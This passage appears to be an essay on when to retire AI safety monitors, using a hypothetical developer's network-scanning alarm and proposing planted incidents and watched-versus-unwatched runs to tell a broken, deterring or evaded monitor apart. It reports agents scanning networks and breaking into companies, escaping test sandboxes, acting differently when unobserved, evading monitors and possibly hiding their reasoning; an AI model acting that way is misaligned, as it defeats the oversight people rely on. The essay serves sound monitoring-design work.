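| Entry | Calder's alarm for network scanning |
|---|---|
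| Why it exists | An agent scanned the network before breaking into another company |
| What it costs | 500 false alarms and 250 hours of checking a year |
| What would justify removal | Test environments no longer share a network, or another monitor catches the same planted scans with fewer false alarms |
| Who decides, and when | The head of security, after 12 months and whenever the model changes |

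Calder writes down the conditions for removal in advance, so whoever later removes the alarm is carrying out an agreed plan and has some protection from blame. Removal also doesn't have to be total. *Beyond implementation*, a medical paper on withdrawing practices that don't help patients, recommends deciding whether to stop a practice completely, reduce it, restrict it or replace it.

### Alarms that never sound

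A checklist item that has never caught anything may still deter the behaviour it checks for, so its record alone doesn't show that it can be removed. For example, nobody can count how many people, if any, decided against bringing explosives to an airport because they expected to have to take off their shoes.

An alarm can also stay silent for other reasons. The danger may be so rare that a working alarm seldom goes off. Calder expects a real alert from its scanning alarm only about once every two years, so there is an 11% chance of five years without one even if nothing has changed. The alarm may also be broken, or a model may have learned to do the same thing in a way the alarm doesn't recognise.

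Two tests distinguish between most of these explanations. The first is to plant a harmless imitation of the incident and see whether it triggers the alarm. The second is to run the model in a sealed simulation, telling it in half the runs that it is being monitored and in the rest that it isn't. A hidden copy of the monitor records every run, and people read a sample of the transcripts to catch anything it misses.

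| Why the alarm is silent | Planted incident | Model told that nobody is watching | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is broken | No alarm | Tells you nothing yet | Repair it and test again |
| It deters the behaviour | Alarm | More attempts | Keep it |
| The model evades it | Alarm for obvious versions only | Attempts become more open | Replace it |
| The danger is rare | Alarm | No change | Keep it if it costs little |
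| The danger has gone | Alarm | No change | Retire it |

Suppose Calder does 300 runs of each kind and sees no attempts when the model thinks it is being watched and 12 when it doesn't. If the message made no difference, all 12 would fall in the second group only about 1 time in 4,000, so the alarm is almost certainly deterring something. If Calder sees no attempts in either group, the rate in each is probably below 1%, and deterrence can't be preventing much in that situation. However, a model may behave well because it suspects that the promise of privacy is part of a test. The result also applies only to the model that Calder tested.

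The tests give the same results for the last two rows of the table. To tell a rare danger from one that has gone, someone has to identify a change that removed the danger, such as the end of a shared network. For shoe removal at airports, the change was better equipment. A scanner that can find explosives in a shoe while a passenger is wearing it should also keep most of the deterrent effect, because an attacker still expects to be caught.

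### What AI developers added in 2026

In August Anthropic described several additions that followed its incidents: the classifier that blocks escapes from test environments, a similar one for training, monitoring of most other internal work by agents, and a set of practices for outside testers. It gave no expiry date or removal condition for any of them. It plans to extend the testers' practices beyond evaluations and to write companion practices for partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

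OpenAI has a rule for dropping a whole category of danger from its framework, and it tuned one of its monitors to interrupt users less often, but neither is a procedure for retiring a single monitor or test. Researchers have offered little help so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), omits monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

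Anthropic reasonably removed nothing from its monitoring in August, a month after disclosing break-ins that its existing monitoring had missed. But it could set criteria for retiring monitors. It did something similar in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before going back.

Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced the accident to misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. During the month-long freeze that followed, it rebuilt its review process and required every repaired training environment to be certified again before use. A developer could similarly review its indicators once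 a year and keep only those that someone is prepared to certify again.

A hacking test on which every new model scores 100% would be easy to judge. It cannot be deterring anything, so a developer can replace it with a harder one, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws. Anthropic's escape classifier would be harder to judge. If it flags nothing for a year, the sandboxes may be secure, the models may have stopped trying to escape, or they may have found routes that it doesn't recognise. Anthropic anticipated the last possibility in training, where it modified the classifier to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

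The planted test is partly in place. Anthropic asks outside testers to have each model try to break out of its sandbox, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins, and does the same itself. If the classifier is running during that exercise and flags nothing, it needs repair. Anthropic would still have to compare models that expect to be watched with models that don't, and write down what result would justify switching the classifier off. This is easiest now, while the people who built the classifier remember which incident each part was for.
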